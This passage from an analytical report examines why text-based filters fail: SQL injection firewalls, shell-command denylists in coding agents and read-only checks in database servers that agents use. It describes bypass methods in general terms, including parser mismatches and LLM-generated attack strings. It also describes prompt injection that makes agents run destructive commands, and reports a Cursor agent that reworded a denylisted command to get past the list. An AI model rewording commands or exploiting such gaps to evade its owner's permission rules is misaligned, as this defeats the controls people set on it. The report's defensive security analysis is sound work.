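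Microsoft's *SQL Injection Attack* (2008) nevertheless lists stored procedures among three strategies to eradicate SQL injection, alongside parameterised queries and permissions that restrict an account to executing procedures. The two positions are compatible if the procedures contain fixed SQL, but a developer who read only Microsoft's list could easily have written the login check above.

### Dynamic SQL

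From late 2007, automated attacks planted malicious scripts in the databases of websites that ran Microsoft's ASP software. Web App Defender's *Mass SQL Injection Attacks Infect Thousands of Websites* (2008) cites a count of at least 70,000 infected sites in January 2008. Virus Bulletin's *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages* (2008) reports that by late April the attacks had infected more than half a million pages, including some on United Nations and British government sites.

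Microsoft's *Anatomy of a SQL Injection Incident, Part 2* reconstructs one of these attacks from the logs. The web server received an address containing a long run of digits and a short instruction to decode them and run the result. The database decoded the digits into a small program and ran it. The program used the database's own catalogs to find every text column in every table, and added the script to each value. A filter on the incoming request could not have found any table name or the command that changed the data, because neither existed in readable form until the database decoded the digits.

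This also let one attack work against databases with different structures, whereas earlier attackers had needed to know or discover how each one was built. Microsoft writes that the new attack could hit virtually any ASP page that built its queries from the web address. The pages shared no code, and the attackers exploited no flaw in Microsoft's own products.

Microsoft told developers to fix the pages, mainly with parameterised queries, and told administrators to give each application's database account only the privileges it needed. It described keyword filtering as a temporary workaround, because the vulnerable code remains and an attacker might still reach it.

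With dynamic SQL, an attack can also happen long after the input was checked. Halfond and colleagues describe second-order injection, in which an application correctly escapes a visitor's text and stores it. Weeks later, another part of the application retrieves the text, treats it as safe because it came from the application's own database, and builds a query with it.

### Contests and experiments

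Individual cases prove only that a filter can fail, but a public contest the ModSecurity team ran in 2011 gives some idea of how much effort that takes. According to TaoSecurity's *SQL Injection Challenge and Time-Based Security* (2011), entrants had to extract certain information from one of four deliberately vulnerable demonstration sites without triggering an alert from the Core Rule Set. LevelBlue, which now hosts the contest's pages, explains that a banner appeared at the top of the page whenever the rules detected an attack. Entrants could therefore see at once whether an attempt had set off the filter and adjust it.

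More than 650 people took part, counted by network address, and the organisers published nine successful bypasses. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge* reports that the winners needed an average of 433 requests and 72 hours, and that the quickest needed 118 requests and ten hours. These averages exclude everyone who gave up, so they don't measure how likely an attacker was to succeed. The organisers acknowledge that the numbers could be too high or too low, depending on the defences and the attacker's skill.

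Several of the nine bypasses worked because the filter and the database interpreted the start or end of a SQL comment differently. In one case, the organisers had not switched on a set of rules that would have caught the attack, and in another, the rules didn't inspect the part of the request that contained it. After the first winner's entry, the organisers tightened the rules. This stopped another entrant's method, but he found a different one. The organisers later rewrote much of the rule set. They concluded that regular expressions, the pattern language in which the rules are written, cannot capture all the possible logic of SQL.

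Machine learning did no better in early tests. Demetrio and Costa (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, built a tool that repeatedly rewords an attack while preserving what it does. They trained several machine-learning firewalls on their own collection of queries, and the tool got past all of them. As *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) explains, the tool keeps changes that lower the score the firewall uses to detect attacks, so it needs access to a score that a real firewall wouldn't normally disclose. *ModSec-AdvLearn* also used the tool to show that standard configurations of the Core Rule Set could be bypassed. All the results up to this point describe older filters, because vendors and volunteers have since revised the rules many times.

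In a newer test, *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) changed the headers and structure of web requests but left the attack text inside them unchanged. They sent 373,670 generated requests through five firewalls with default settings to small applications built with six common web frameworks. They counted a bypass when the firewall let a request through and the application recovered the attack text from it, and they confirmed 1,207 bypasses. This is a count of distinct failures that an automated search could find, so dividing it by the number of requests would not give a meaningful bypass rate. The abstract lists Amazon's firewall among the five with bypasses, but a table of the tested products marks it as the only one that was not bypassed.

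The cause was a parser mismatch one level above SQL. The firewall and the application interpreted the same request differently, so the firewall inspected a harmless part while the application used a harmful one. Akhavani and colleagues also built a proxy that checks each request strictly against the published internet standards. It had no rules about attacks, but it corrected or blocked every bypass they had found.

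The largest recent test used language models to write the attacks. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, compared seven generators against ten firewall configurations. Some of the generators gave a model a library of known attacks to draw on, and one made it plan in steps and revise its work after criticism from a second model. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are all well behind those of late 2026. For comparison, the test included attack strings modelled on those of sqlmap, a standard tool for finding injection flaws, and strings from GPT-4o with no special help. ModSecurity and a similar firewall, Coraza, both ran the Core Rule Set at three levels of strictness. These are the shares of strings that each firewall let through:

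| Firewall | Best of the seven generators | sqlmap-style strings | GPT-4o without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain (machine learning) | 92.49% | 38.18% | 60.28% |
| CNN-WAF (machine learning) | 80.48% | 50.72% | 51.16% |
| Cloudflare | 49.50% | 13.70% | 7.28% |
| Amazon Web Services | 33.00% | 14.96% | 0.92% |
| ModSecurity, lowest strictness | 16.26% | 12.94% | 0.54% |
| Coraza, lowest strictness | 14.74% | 11.54% | 0.32% |
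| ModSecurity, two stricter levels | up to 0.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Coraza, two stricter levels | up to 2.10% | 0% | 0% |

The headline result, an average bypass rate of 22.73% for the best generator, is misleading because it counts the share of strings that ran successfully on a MySQL test database as the bypass rate of an eleventh firewall. Over the ten firewalls alone, that generator averages 18.6% by the published figures, and another does better, at 20.6%. Even the corrected averages combine two research prototypes that block little with strict rule sets that block nearly everything, so they don't represent any firewall that someone would install.

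The rates for single firewalls also need care. One generator reached 49.50% against Cloudflare, but fewer than a quarter of its strings were distinct, so a few successful patterns may account for much of that figure. Karakoc and Yilmaz sorted the 813 strings behind the 16.26% by hand and found that 11.2% were malformed and another 29.3% were only always-true expressions, which they consider no real threat. Excluding both groups lowers the rate to about 10%. But excluding always-true expressions is debatable, since Halfond and colleagues list them as a way to get past a login page.

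The strict rule sets gave the most encouraging result for text filters in this record. However, the rates don't show how many legitimate requests the strict rules block, and a firewall that refused every request would also score 0%. The rates also measure only the share of individual strings that got through. The generator that revised its strings was trying to satisfy another model, whereas the 2011 entrants could test and revise theirs on the actual filter, and nine eventually got through.

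### What the firewalls are good for

People who run firewalls know most of this, but their case for using them doesn't depend on a perfect filter, because most attacks on websites don't come from someone who has spent three days studying one site. Web App Defender points out that the Core Rules already available in January 2008 would have blocked that month's mass attack, because one rule detected a conversion function in the request. Ordinary visitors almost never put such a function in a web address, so a crude rule was enough. In the 2026 test, the two commercial firewalls stopped about 85% of the sqlmap-style strings, and an older study that Karakoc and Yilmaz cite put the figure at 94%. A developer of sqlmap, whom LevelBlue quotes, guessed that blocking a few keywords would keep 95% of attackers away from a small site and that the other 5% would eventually find a way in.

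An administrator can also install a filter faster than a programmer can repair a website. In a June security advisory, Microsoft (2008) offered administrators a tool with configurable deny rules as a "stopgap solution" while they fixed their applications. This was sensible advice for an owner who had hundreds of old pages and was already under attack.

Finally, a refused request can warn defenders of an attack. The organisers of the 2011 contest argued that a firewall should make an attack slow and visible enough for people to respond. The fastest winner took ten hours, which TaoSecurity treated as the time a security team would have to notice the attempts and step in, and it thought that would be difficult. The organisers' argument depends on somebody reading the alerts, because a firewall alone only delays a determined attacker's success.

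### From a web attacker to an agent

A web attacker usually controls only part of a query and must first break out of the place meant for a name or a number. An agent with `execute_sql` writes the whole query, so the escaping failures matter less for agents, except where a tool inserts the agent's values into its own query. The other three families apply almost unchanged, because they depend on what the database does with a text, not on who wrote it. A tool's denylist that omits a dialect's newer syntax has the same gap as a firewall that doesn't recognize that syntax. A filter that sees only the call can't tell what `close_year` does, just as it can't tell what SQL a procedure will assemble.

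Forbidden queries from an agent are also harder to recognise than attacks through a web form. Any SQL in a web form is suspicious, so a single function name was enough to recognise the attack of 2008. Everything an agent sends to `execute_sql` is SQL, so the filter has to tell permitted SQL from forbidden SQL, and the words that identified attacks on websites also appear in the SQL for legitimate reports. Similar rules in front of an agent therefore can't be expected to match the low bypass rates of strict web rules, unless the owner accepts many more refusals of legitimate work.

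An agent also gets much more feedback than a web attacker usually does. On a well-run site, the attacker sees no error messages and has to infer the data from small changes in a page. Halfond and colleagues mention a reported speed of one byte per second for such methods. The 2008 attack script did better when it received error messages, because it used them to choose its next step. An agent normally gets the refusal, the database's errors and the rows of every successful query. The closest precedent is the 2011 contest with its warning banner. The winners made an average of 433 requests in 72 hours. An agent making one tool call every ten seconds would make that many in 72 minutes. It might not find a bypass in that time, because the entrants were skilled people who had set out to find one and spent much of those hours thinking.

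Filtering an agent's queries is easier than filtering web requests in some ways. A web firewall receives only a fragment of the eventual query, while a check in front of an agent's tool receives the complete query and can be configured for the database that will run it. The check can therefore parse the query, as three of the 2006 tools that handled encodings well did. The tool can also do without most of the layers of web formatting that caused the failures in *WAFFLED*. The host can identify which agent made each attempt and end the session after a few refusals, while a website can't easily tell whether two requests come from the same person.

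Web developers can repair the code behind a filter by switching to parameterised queries, after which gaps in the filter matter much less. A tool built to run whatever SQL a model writes has no equivalent repair. Of Microsoft's 2008 recommendations, only limiting what the database account may do still applies in full to such a tool. An owner who relies on a text filter instead is using a stopgap as a permanent defence.

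## Surveys of command denylists in coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work by running shell commands. The shell reads a line of text, identifies the program it names and runs that program with the arguments that follow. Many programmers keep a denylist of commands in their project's settings, which anyone can read if the project is public on GitHub. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of real lists and check what they fail to block. These surveys cover shell commands, not SQL, but the rules look much like the shop's ban on the word "delete".

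### What 1,709 lists leave out

Chen and Lin collected lists for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. They found Claude Code lists in 24,453 repositories and drew 1,000 of these at random. Adding 136 lists for Codex and 573 for OpenCode gave them 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules, about eight per list. Most came from little-known projects. Only 11 of the repositories had 1,000 or more stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub.

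One list has six rules, all about environment variable files, where projects often store passwords. Each rule names a common program for displaying or searching text. The list omits other standard programs that can also print a file, though that isn't their main purpose.

To find such gaps at scale, Chen and Lin chose seven things a command can do to a file: print its contents, write to it, create it, delete it, copy it, change its access permissions, or change its owner or group. For each program on a standard Debian Linux system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the documentation and proposed arguments that might perform one of these operations. A sandbox ran each proposal on a test file and checked the effect. A proposal for printing a file's contents counted only if a random token from the file appeared in the output, and a proposal for deletion only if the file was gone afterwards. The model's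 mistakes could therefore make the search miss gaps but not report false ones. Chen and Lin put the commands that the lists refuse through the same steps to learn which operations each list was blocking. The search took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

Of the lists that blocked one way of performing an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% allowed another way, depending on the operation. When Chen and Lin divided the lists by agent or by popularity, the share stayed above 44% in every group. The most popular projects had the lowest share for four of the seven operations, but this may be chance, since only 11 lists came from those projects.

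They also counted how many entries an incomplete list would need before it covered every route they had found:

| Operation | Fewest additions | Mean | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a file's contents | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Change access permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

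The work needed to close the gaps varies widely. A user could add the missing entries for access permissions in a few minutes, but is unlikely to add 200 entries to protect a password file. The larger numbers may overstate the work, though. Elsewhere in the study, Chen and Lin find only 144 commands that perform at least one of the seven operations, so the 217 for reading probably includes several forms of the same command. One rule blocking the whole command would cover all its forms, but would also block its harmless uses.

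The vendors' own lists have gaps too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews commands instead of the user. When this mode starts, Claude Code uses a built-in list to identify and drop any of the user's allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a text-processing program, present on every Unix system, that can start a shell. They reported the omission to Anthropic. It affects only users who have an allow rule for that program. In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic describes the list as "best-effort" and says any such list will be incomplete.

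### Why the gaps are there

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why denylists omit some commands. One is that the people who write denylists don't know the commands they leave out. If so, rarely used commands should be more likely than popular ones to be bypasses. Using Debian's installation statistics to measure popularity, they found this pattern for every operation except deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

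Another explanation is that authors know about some commands but leave them off their lists because the commands have other uses. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as confirmation that the omissions are deliberate, but the evidence is weaker than that because they add up the bypasses across all seven operations. A command that can read, write and copy has three chances to get past a list, even if the list's author never considered its other uses.

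Chen and Lin reject the third explanation, that a command's dangerous ability is hidden behind its apparent purpose. They checked which operations each program's entry mentions in TLDR pages, a collection of short usage guides. Of the commands whose page mentions an operation, 40.1% were bypasses for it, against 5.7% of the rest. They conclude that denylist authors miss commands "documented in plain sight". But the explanation remains open, because the rest includes every program on the machine that can't perform the operation. That group's rate would be low whatever denylist authors overlook. A fair test would compare only the commands that can perform the operation.

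A language model with the manuals can find the gaps in a denylist for $25. Both the list's owner and an attacker who reads the list in the project's repository can run this search.

### What the authors wanted

The headline percentages depend on a guess about each denylist author's aim. Chen and Lin assume that if a list refuses one command that deletes files, its author wanted to prevent deletion. Some authors want less. In July 2025, tumeden, a user of the code editor Cursor, reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that the agent had started a denylisted program by writing the command in a slightly different form. The user had listed the program because the agent kept starting an unwanted web server, which was annoying, and not because the program was dangerous.

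Policy files for Google's Gemini CLI are better evidence of what their authors intend, because an author can include a message that the model receives when a command is refused. Lian and colleagues collected such files from GitHub on 27 November 2026, excluding copies of the policies that ship with the product. At least 62 of the 403 distinct messages suggested another way to continue. One policy that blocks a sweeping form of deletion tells the agent to "use safer targeted tools". Its author evidently accepts that the agent will delete files and wants it to do so carefully, but Chen and Lin's method would count the policy as an incomplete ban on deletion.

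The same files show that text matching isn't limited to Chen and Lin's three agents. Of 468 deny rules for shell commands, 437 (93%) match a prefix or a pattern. The sample covers only rules that carry a message, so it may overrepresent authors who write their policies carefully. One of these authors had tested an earlier list against 145 of their own bypass attempts, and 94 got through.

Chen and Lin's measure also counts a single missed route as a failure, however obscure. That standard is suitable for judging a defence against attackers but much too strict for judging protection against mistakes.

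A command that Chen and Lin count as a bypass gets past the denylist but may still need the user's approval before it runs, depending on the agent's settings. They discount that step because users approve nearly everything.

In other respects, the study understates the problem. It leaves out network operations, such as sending a password file to another machine, because checking them would require simulated servers. It covers only single commands, although a shell lets the agent chain commands or feed one command's output into another. It also includes only routes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated. Chen and Lin therefore call their figures a lower bound.

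In the study, a model was instructed to look for ways around the denylists. No agent was working under any of the 1,709 lists. The study therefore shows that workarounds exist and are easy to find, but not how often an agent trying to finish a task would use one.

### Filters that come with the agent

Some agents come with a built-in filter. The security company Adversa AI examined eleven open-source agents in June 2026. Its report, *GuardFall*, says that ten of them left the path from agent to shell exploitable. The count covers more than broken filters. Three of the ten had no text filter by default and relied on the user's approval. Two more ran commands in a sandbox, which worked until Adversa AI switched it off with a documented setting.

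Adversa AI could test the filters of the remaining six agents. Three filters matched patterns against the raw command and performed very poorly. OpenCode's let through all 16 applicable test cases, Goose's let through 22 of 23, and the filter in Hermes, the agent that prompted the review, failed against every class of bypass tested. The filters in Cline and Roo Code, which split a command into words before matching, let through 2 of 13 and 4 of 18. Adversa AI wrote the cases to represent known kinds of bypass, so the fractions indicate the range of bypasses each filter misses, not how often attacks succeed.

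Adversa AI ran the same 13 cases against two configurations of Cline. Eight got through when Cline had only a denylist, and two got through when it also had an allowlist. This agrees with the older argument for allowlists, although 13 cases for one product are limited evidence.

The sixth filter, in Continue, was the only one that Adversa AI judged sound. It breaks a command down much as the shell would and asks the user whenever it can't determine what will run. It automatically approved none of 21 bypass cases. Much of this protection depends on asking the user. In a live test, Continue's default mode blocked or asked about all 24 commands. With automatic approval switched on in the command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. Developers who keep the prompts must answer several per session about harmless commands.

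These results hold only if the agent's model follows the injected instruction and the agent can run commands without approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction when a destructive command looked like a routine part of the project, but not when someone asked for it outright. Adversa AI notes that automated build systems commonly let agents run commands without approval.

More recent counts suggest that the problem is general. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) lists 171 public advisories on bypasses of shell approval from July 2025 to October 2026, 58 of them in ten mainstream coding agents. It also reports a separate test in which all eight production checkers, including Continue's, accepted some commands that broke the policy.

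### How Cursor dropped its denylist

In auto-run mode, the code editor Cursor let its agent run commands without asking. Users could list commands they considered unsafe, and Cursor would ask for permission before running one of them. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (July 2025) described four ways to get around this list. Each either disguised the text of a listed command or moved the command somewhere the filter didn't check.

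Cursor first answered that users should write fuller lists that also covered the programs that made the bypasses possible. This would have helped against some of the four bypasses, but it would also have blocked a good deal of ordinary work. It would not have helped against a disguise that works for any command. The filter compared characters, and the shell accepts infinitely many spellings of the same command, so no list could cover them all. Cursor then told Backslash Security that it would retire the denylist in version 1.3, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the change in August.

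The allowlist that remained was also flawed. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), by HiddenLayer, another security company, describes a parsing error that let an unlisted command run inside an approved one. HiddenLayer reported the error to Cursor on 29 July, and Cursor confirmed a fix on 5 November. Cursor told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox, which at that time worked only on macOS. An allowlist avoids the problem of missing entries, but it works only if it parses commands the same way the shell does.

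Cursor has since moved further from fixed lists. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended default since May 2026 runs allowlisted commands immediately, sandboxes other commands where possible and has a small language model review the rest. Cursor warns that this model can wrongly allow or block commands. It still offers an allowlist-based mode for people who want "deterministic behavior". Cursor's command-line tool also still supports deny rules, which take precedence over allow rules.

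### The case for a denylist

All of this criticism concerns an agent, or someone behind it, trying to get past the list. But many people write denylists because they worry about an agent making a mistake. Backslash Security grants that Cursor's list may have stopped an agent from "naively running" some commands, which many owners would find useful.

A deny rule takes one line to write and almost no time to run, needs no second model, and interrupts nobody until it matches. It always gives the same result for the same text, so the owner can test it once and know what it does. Mistaken commands also tend to have an ordinary form. If denylists mostly omit rarely used commands, as Chen and Lin's finding about popularity suggests, a list may fail their test and still cover the commands an agent is most likely to type by accident. Their exception for deletion weakens this argument where owners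 probably care most.

The usual alternative to a denylist is to write the rule in prose and hope that the model follows it. Anthropic explains in its current documentation for Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, a user asks for a denylist alongside the allowlist because models had been ignoring written rules. The user wants it to block uploading changes to a shared code repository, among other things.

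However, deny rules can replace only a small part of that prose. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A deny rule can enforce a ban on one particular publishing command, but not a ban on putting customers' secrets in logs, because something has to judge what counts as a secret. These percentages cover only the rules that Yan's method detected. In a sample of files that a person read in full, it detected about two-thirds of the eligible rules.

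Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes only modest claims for deny rules. To catch ordinary variations of a blocked command, Claude Code splits compound commands, checks each part and ignores certain harmless prefixes. A deny rule also overrides any allow rule that matches the same command. Even so, Anthropic writes that a deny rule catches a command only in the form the model normally gives it, and warns users not to treat the rule as a security boundary. It refers users to the sandbox for restrictions on files and networks that don't depend on a command's text. This position closely matches the argument for using denylists only as protection against accidents.

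A user can also deny a whole tool by name, and Claude Code then stops offering it to the model. Enforcing such a rule doesn't require interpreting any command text. The shop could likewise withhold `execute_sql` from its agent if the staff can manage with fixed queries.

A serious objection to denylists, even as a guard against accidents, is that people become less careful once they have one. Backslash Security argues that a list gives users a false sense of security, and Adversa AI argues that trust in a filter leads people to switch off human approval. Both companies sell AI security and neither measured the effect, but it is plausible. A denylist makes an agent somewhat safer if it would have run unattended anyway. But when an owner stops reviewing commands because of the list, safety improves only if the list catches more mistakes than the review did. That may not be difficult where people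 already approve almost every request without much thought.

None of these surveys measured the share of agents' harmful mistakes that a typical list catches, which is the number that would decide the matter. The Cursor request also proposes that a refused agent be free to rephrase its command or try a different approach. That is sensible after a slip, but if the user meant to forbid the command's effect, it encourages the agent to find one of the routes to that effect that Chen and Lin counted.

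### From commands to queries

Chen and Lin's numbers don't apply to SQL. Their 217 additions reflect the programs on a Linux machine, which many people wrote over decades without a common design. SQL has only a few kinds of statement that remove rows directly, and each database's manual describes them. For plain statements, the shop's developers could write a complete list in an afternoon.

Functions and stored procedures are the closest thing a database has to installed programs. Developers and extensions keep adding them, and one call can do several things that the function's name may not reveal. A denylist that covers every kind of deletion statement still accepts a call to `close_year`, even if that function deletes rows. As with programs, there is an incentive to leave useful functions off the list, because few reports could do without functions.

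The ways a query can disclose data are likely to be harder to list than the ways it can delete data, as was the case for files. A query can return a column by name, through a view or as part of a longer text, and it can reveal something about the column just by filtering on it. Combining operations is also normal in SQL, where one query often contains several others. Chen and Lin counted a bypass only if a single command achieved it, and a survey of SQL rules that did the same would miss much more than theirs did.

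Their method should transfer to the shop's database better than their numbers. The developers could copy the database, put marked rows in `orders`, call each procedure under the agent's role and see which rows disappear. Unlike a search for the word "delete" in the code, this could also catch a deletion that a procedure builds as dynamic SQL. But it would find only the effects that the chosen arguments and test data trigger, and the developers would have to repeat it whenever somebody changed a procedure.

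## Security advisories for database tools used by agents

Researchers have also looked for security flaws in the database tools that agents use. Researchers and vendors publish these flaws in security advisories, which usually list the affected versions, the conditions for an attack and the fix. Most flaws get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and many get a severity score from 0 to 10.

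The advisories in this section mostly concern MCP servers advertised as read-only. A read-only rule is broader than the shop's ban on deleting orders, because the agent may read data but may not change anything. The servers failed for a few reasons, and fixing one flaw often left another in place.

### Checks of the first word or statement

ExecuteAutomation's open-source MCP server has a tool named `read_query` that was meant only to retrieve data, but its check accepted any query that began with `SELECT`. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the PostgreSQL driver runs several statements from one string, so any statement could follow the first. The entry scores the flaw 8.1 and lists 1.1.0 as the last affected version, with no fixed version. It advises users to restrict the server's database permissions.

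An agent could get past this check by accident. Suppose a manager at the shop asks for a list of March's unpaid orders and wants each one marked for a reminder. The agent may well put the read and the update into one string, and the tool would run both.

ProxySQL, a program that relays queries to MySQL databases, had a stricter check on its `run_sql_readonly` tool. The tool searched the whole string for keywords on a denylist and required an approved first word. It then sent the string over a connection that allowed several statements at once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), a second statement could change the database if its keywords weren't on the denylist, which omitted several kinds of statement. The flaw scored 7.5 for severity.

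In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki, who reported the flaw, describes a test on three official releases. In each, a request to the read-only tool renamed a table. The tool's response showed only the successful read at the start of the string, so a user or agent reading it would have had no reason to suspect a change. The only outward sign was an error on the next request, because the server had left some results unread.

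To exploit this, an attacker had to reach ProxySQL's MCP endpoint, which worked without a password if the administrator hadn't set one. The damage depended on the database account's permissions. Sawicki recommended refusing multiple statements and replacing the keyword search with a real parser. OSV links the fix to changes in both the query check and the code that opens connections. OSV's description lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 as affected and 3.0.9 as fixed, while Sawicki lists 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 as affected and 4.0.9 as fixed. OSV's list of affected versions does include the version 4 releases, but someone running one of them who reads only the description could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

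In 2026 the internet security company Akamai reported similar flaws in servers for two analytics databases, Apache Doris and Apache Pinot. The Doris server had a security component that verified users, assigned them clearance levels and validated each query, but it validated only the first part of the query. The server also took the database's name from a separate field and pasted it unchecked in front of the query, so an attacker with access to a connected client could put SQL in that field. Apache released a patch about a month after Akamai's report.

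The Pinot flaw scored 10.0, the maximum severity, but it is weaker evidence against text filters than the score suggests. StarTree's server checked only that a query began with `SELECT`. When it accepted connections over HTTP, it didn't check who was connecting, so anyone who could reach it could read any table. A perfect read-only check would have allowed those reads too. *CVE-2026-49257*, an article from the access-control company Permit.io, classes the flaw as missing authentication and notes that the exposed tools could also change the database's configuration. StarTree later added an optional login, which Akamai found lowered the severity but left the weak query check in the code.

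### A transaction that the query could end

Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL itself blocks writes, and had no text filter. This is much better than checking a query's first word. If the shop's agent called `close_year` this way, PostgreSQL would block the deletion when the procedure reached it, whatever the procedure was called.

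The server let the agent send any SQL, including the commands that begin and end a transaction. Datadog Security Labs found that the driver accepted several statements in one string, so a query could end the transaction and run further statements outside it, where only the account's ordinary PostgreSQL privileges applied. Datadog demonstrated the weakness by deleting every table.

Datadog calls the flaw SQL injection. The term fits even though the tool was designed to run any query it receives, because the server placed one command before the query and another after it, and relied on the query staying between them. Websites that inserted a visitor's input between fixed pieces of SQL had the same flaw.

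An attacker needed an account with write permission and a way to get the query to the server, such as asking a company's chatbot to run it. Datadog recommends a restricted account but found that it would not prevent every problem. The server reused its database connections, so a query that escaped the transaction could also change the connection's settings. One user could set a time limit so short that other users' queries failed until the server replaced the connection.

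The repaired server sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement, and closes the connection after every call. A query can still end the transaction, but no other statement can follow it. The software company Zed Industries released this fix in its own version of the server in April 2025, on the same day Datadog sent it.

Anthropic was slower to fix its package, which it first released on 19 November 2024. A researcher unconnected with Datadog reported the flaw eight days later, but Anthropic didn't repair the source code until May 2025. It archived the project the same day and didn't release a repaired package. In August 2025 the flawed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week, though this isn't a count of users because automated builds can download a package repeatedly.

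### Reads that do more than read

ExecuteAutomation's check had a second gap, because a single `SELECT` can call functions with side effects, including administrative functions that come with PostgreSQL. The security researcher Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used ordinary-looking reads to find another user's running query and stop it.

Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes the same kind of gap in a different product and attributes it to simplistic filtering that did not account for what PostgreSQL's functions can do.

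A read-only transaction would have helped with only some of these functions. PostgreSQL refuses writes to ordinary tables in such a transaction, even when a function attempts them. But stopping another user's query or changing a setting isn't a write to a table, so the transaction doesn't prevent it. This may not matter if the shop's only concern is that nobody deletes orders, but if it also needs its website to keep running, it has to restrict who can call such functions.

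### Lists with missing entries

AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools from Amazon Web Services, used a denylist in its PostgreSQL server. In September 2026, AWS disclosed two flaws in the server's SQL validation. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so an attacker could change data even though the server was supposed to allow only reads. A separate write-up, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, identifies the missing entry as a function that changes the database's settings, so the flaw is also an example of a read with side effects.

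The other flaw could do more damage. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes how an attacker could run operating-system commands on the database's host machine while the server was in its default read-only mode. The server's check allowed a PostgreSQL statement that can pass data to another program. The flaw affected only owners who ran PostgreSQL on their own machines and had given the agent's role superuser status or permission to run programs.

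AWS describes the attacker in both cases as unauthenticated, but the attacker could reach the database only through an authorised user. The attacker had to plant SQL in content such as the notes of an order in the shop, and the user then had to bring that content to the server through an agent.

Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws, partly by adding entries to the denylist. It came out on 25 June, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, so anyone who updated promptly was protected from both flaws before learning of them. But the package is open source, so during those weeks an attacker could have compared the old and new versions to see what the old list lacked. The longer denylist may still have gaps. In both bulletins, AWS calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control.

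A third AWS flaw, in the server for MySQL, has a different cause. The official record, as given in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), classifies it as an incomplete list, but describes filter patterns that did not treat a comment between two words as a space. MySQL does, so the filter could miss a statement that was on its list. This is a parser mismatch, and adding entries to the list would not have fixed it. Entrants in the 2011 ModSecurity contest had already exploited differences in how filters and databases read comments, so the designers of a new filter could have known about the problem.

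AWS fixed the MySQL server in version 1.0.23. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the real boundary is the configured database user's permissions. Anthropic and Cursor have also described their command lists as "best-effort".

It is debatable whether a bypass of this kind is the vendor's fault. An owner can give an agent a read-only account, and one who connects it as a superuser takes a large risk. Sawicki accepts that the account's permissions limit the damage but still considers the ProxySQL bypass a flaw, because callers who were allowed to use a read-only tool could use it to write. This seems right where the vendor advertises read-only mode as a guarantee. AWS's wording is more candid, but a user who sees "read-only" in a list of settings may never read the bulletin that explains its limits.

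### What the severity scores measure

The table lists the main cases. AWS marked all three of its bulletins "Important" but gave no numerical scores, so the score for its MySQL server comes from the CVE record.

| Server | Check | What got past it | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuteAutomation | Query begins with `SELECT` | Later statements; functions with side effects | 8.1 | None listed |
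| ProxySQL | Keyword denylist and approved first word | Later statements | 7.5 | 3.0.9 or 4.0.9, depending on the account |
| Apache Pinot | Query begins with `SELECT` | Reads of any table by anyone who could connect | 10.0 | Optional login; query check unchanged |
| Anthropic's reference server | Read-only transaction | Statements run after ending the transaction | No score | Zed's version 0.1.4; original package unrepaired |
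| AWS Labs, PostgreSQL | Denylist | A function that changes settings | "Important" | 1.1.7 |
| AWS Labs, PostgreSQL | The same validation component | A statement that runs outside programs | "Important" | 1.1.7 |
| AWS Labs, MySQL | Denylist of patterns | Listed statements containing comments | 5.7 | 1.0.23 |

The scores don't reliably show how badly each check failed. ExecuteAutomation's server and ProxySQL both let a caller add a second statement, but ExecuteAutomation's score counts serious harm to confidentiality and availability and none to data integrity, while ProxySQL's counts serious harm to integrity alone. The difference roughly matches what each researcher demonstrated. Tal looked at other users' queries and stopped one through ExecuteAutomation's server, and Sawicki renamed a table through ProxySQL. With suitable privileges, an attacker could probably have done all of this through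 either server.

Scores also depend on how an attacker reaches the tool. Pinot scored the maximum of 10 largely because it required no login. The ProxySQL score applies only if the administrator left the password empty, so that no login is needed. A high score doesn't imply a crude check. Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* reports a 9.2 for a server that parses queries instead of matching their text.

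### How common the flaws are

Advisories alone can't show how common the flaws are, because nobody publishes an advisory for a server that passes a test. An estimate requires testing a set of servers and counting how many pass.

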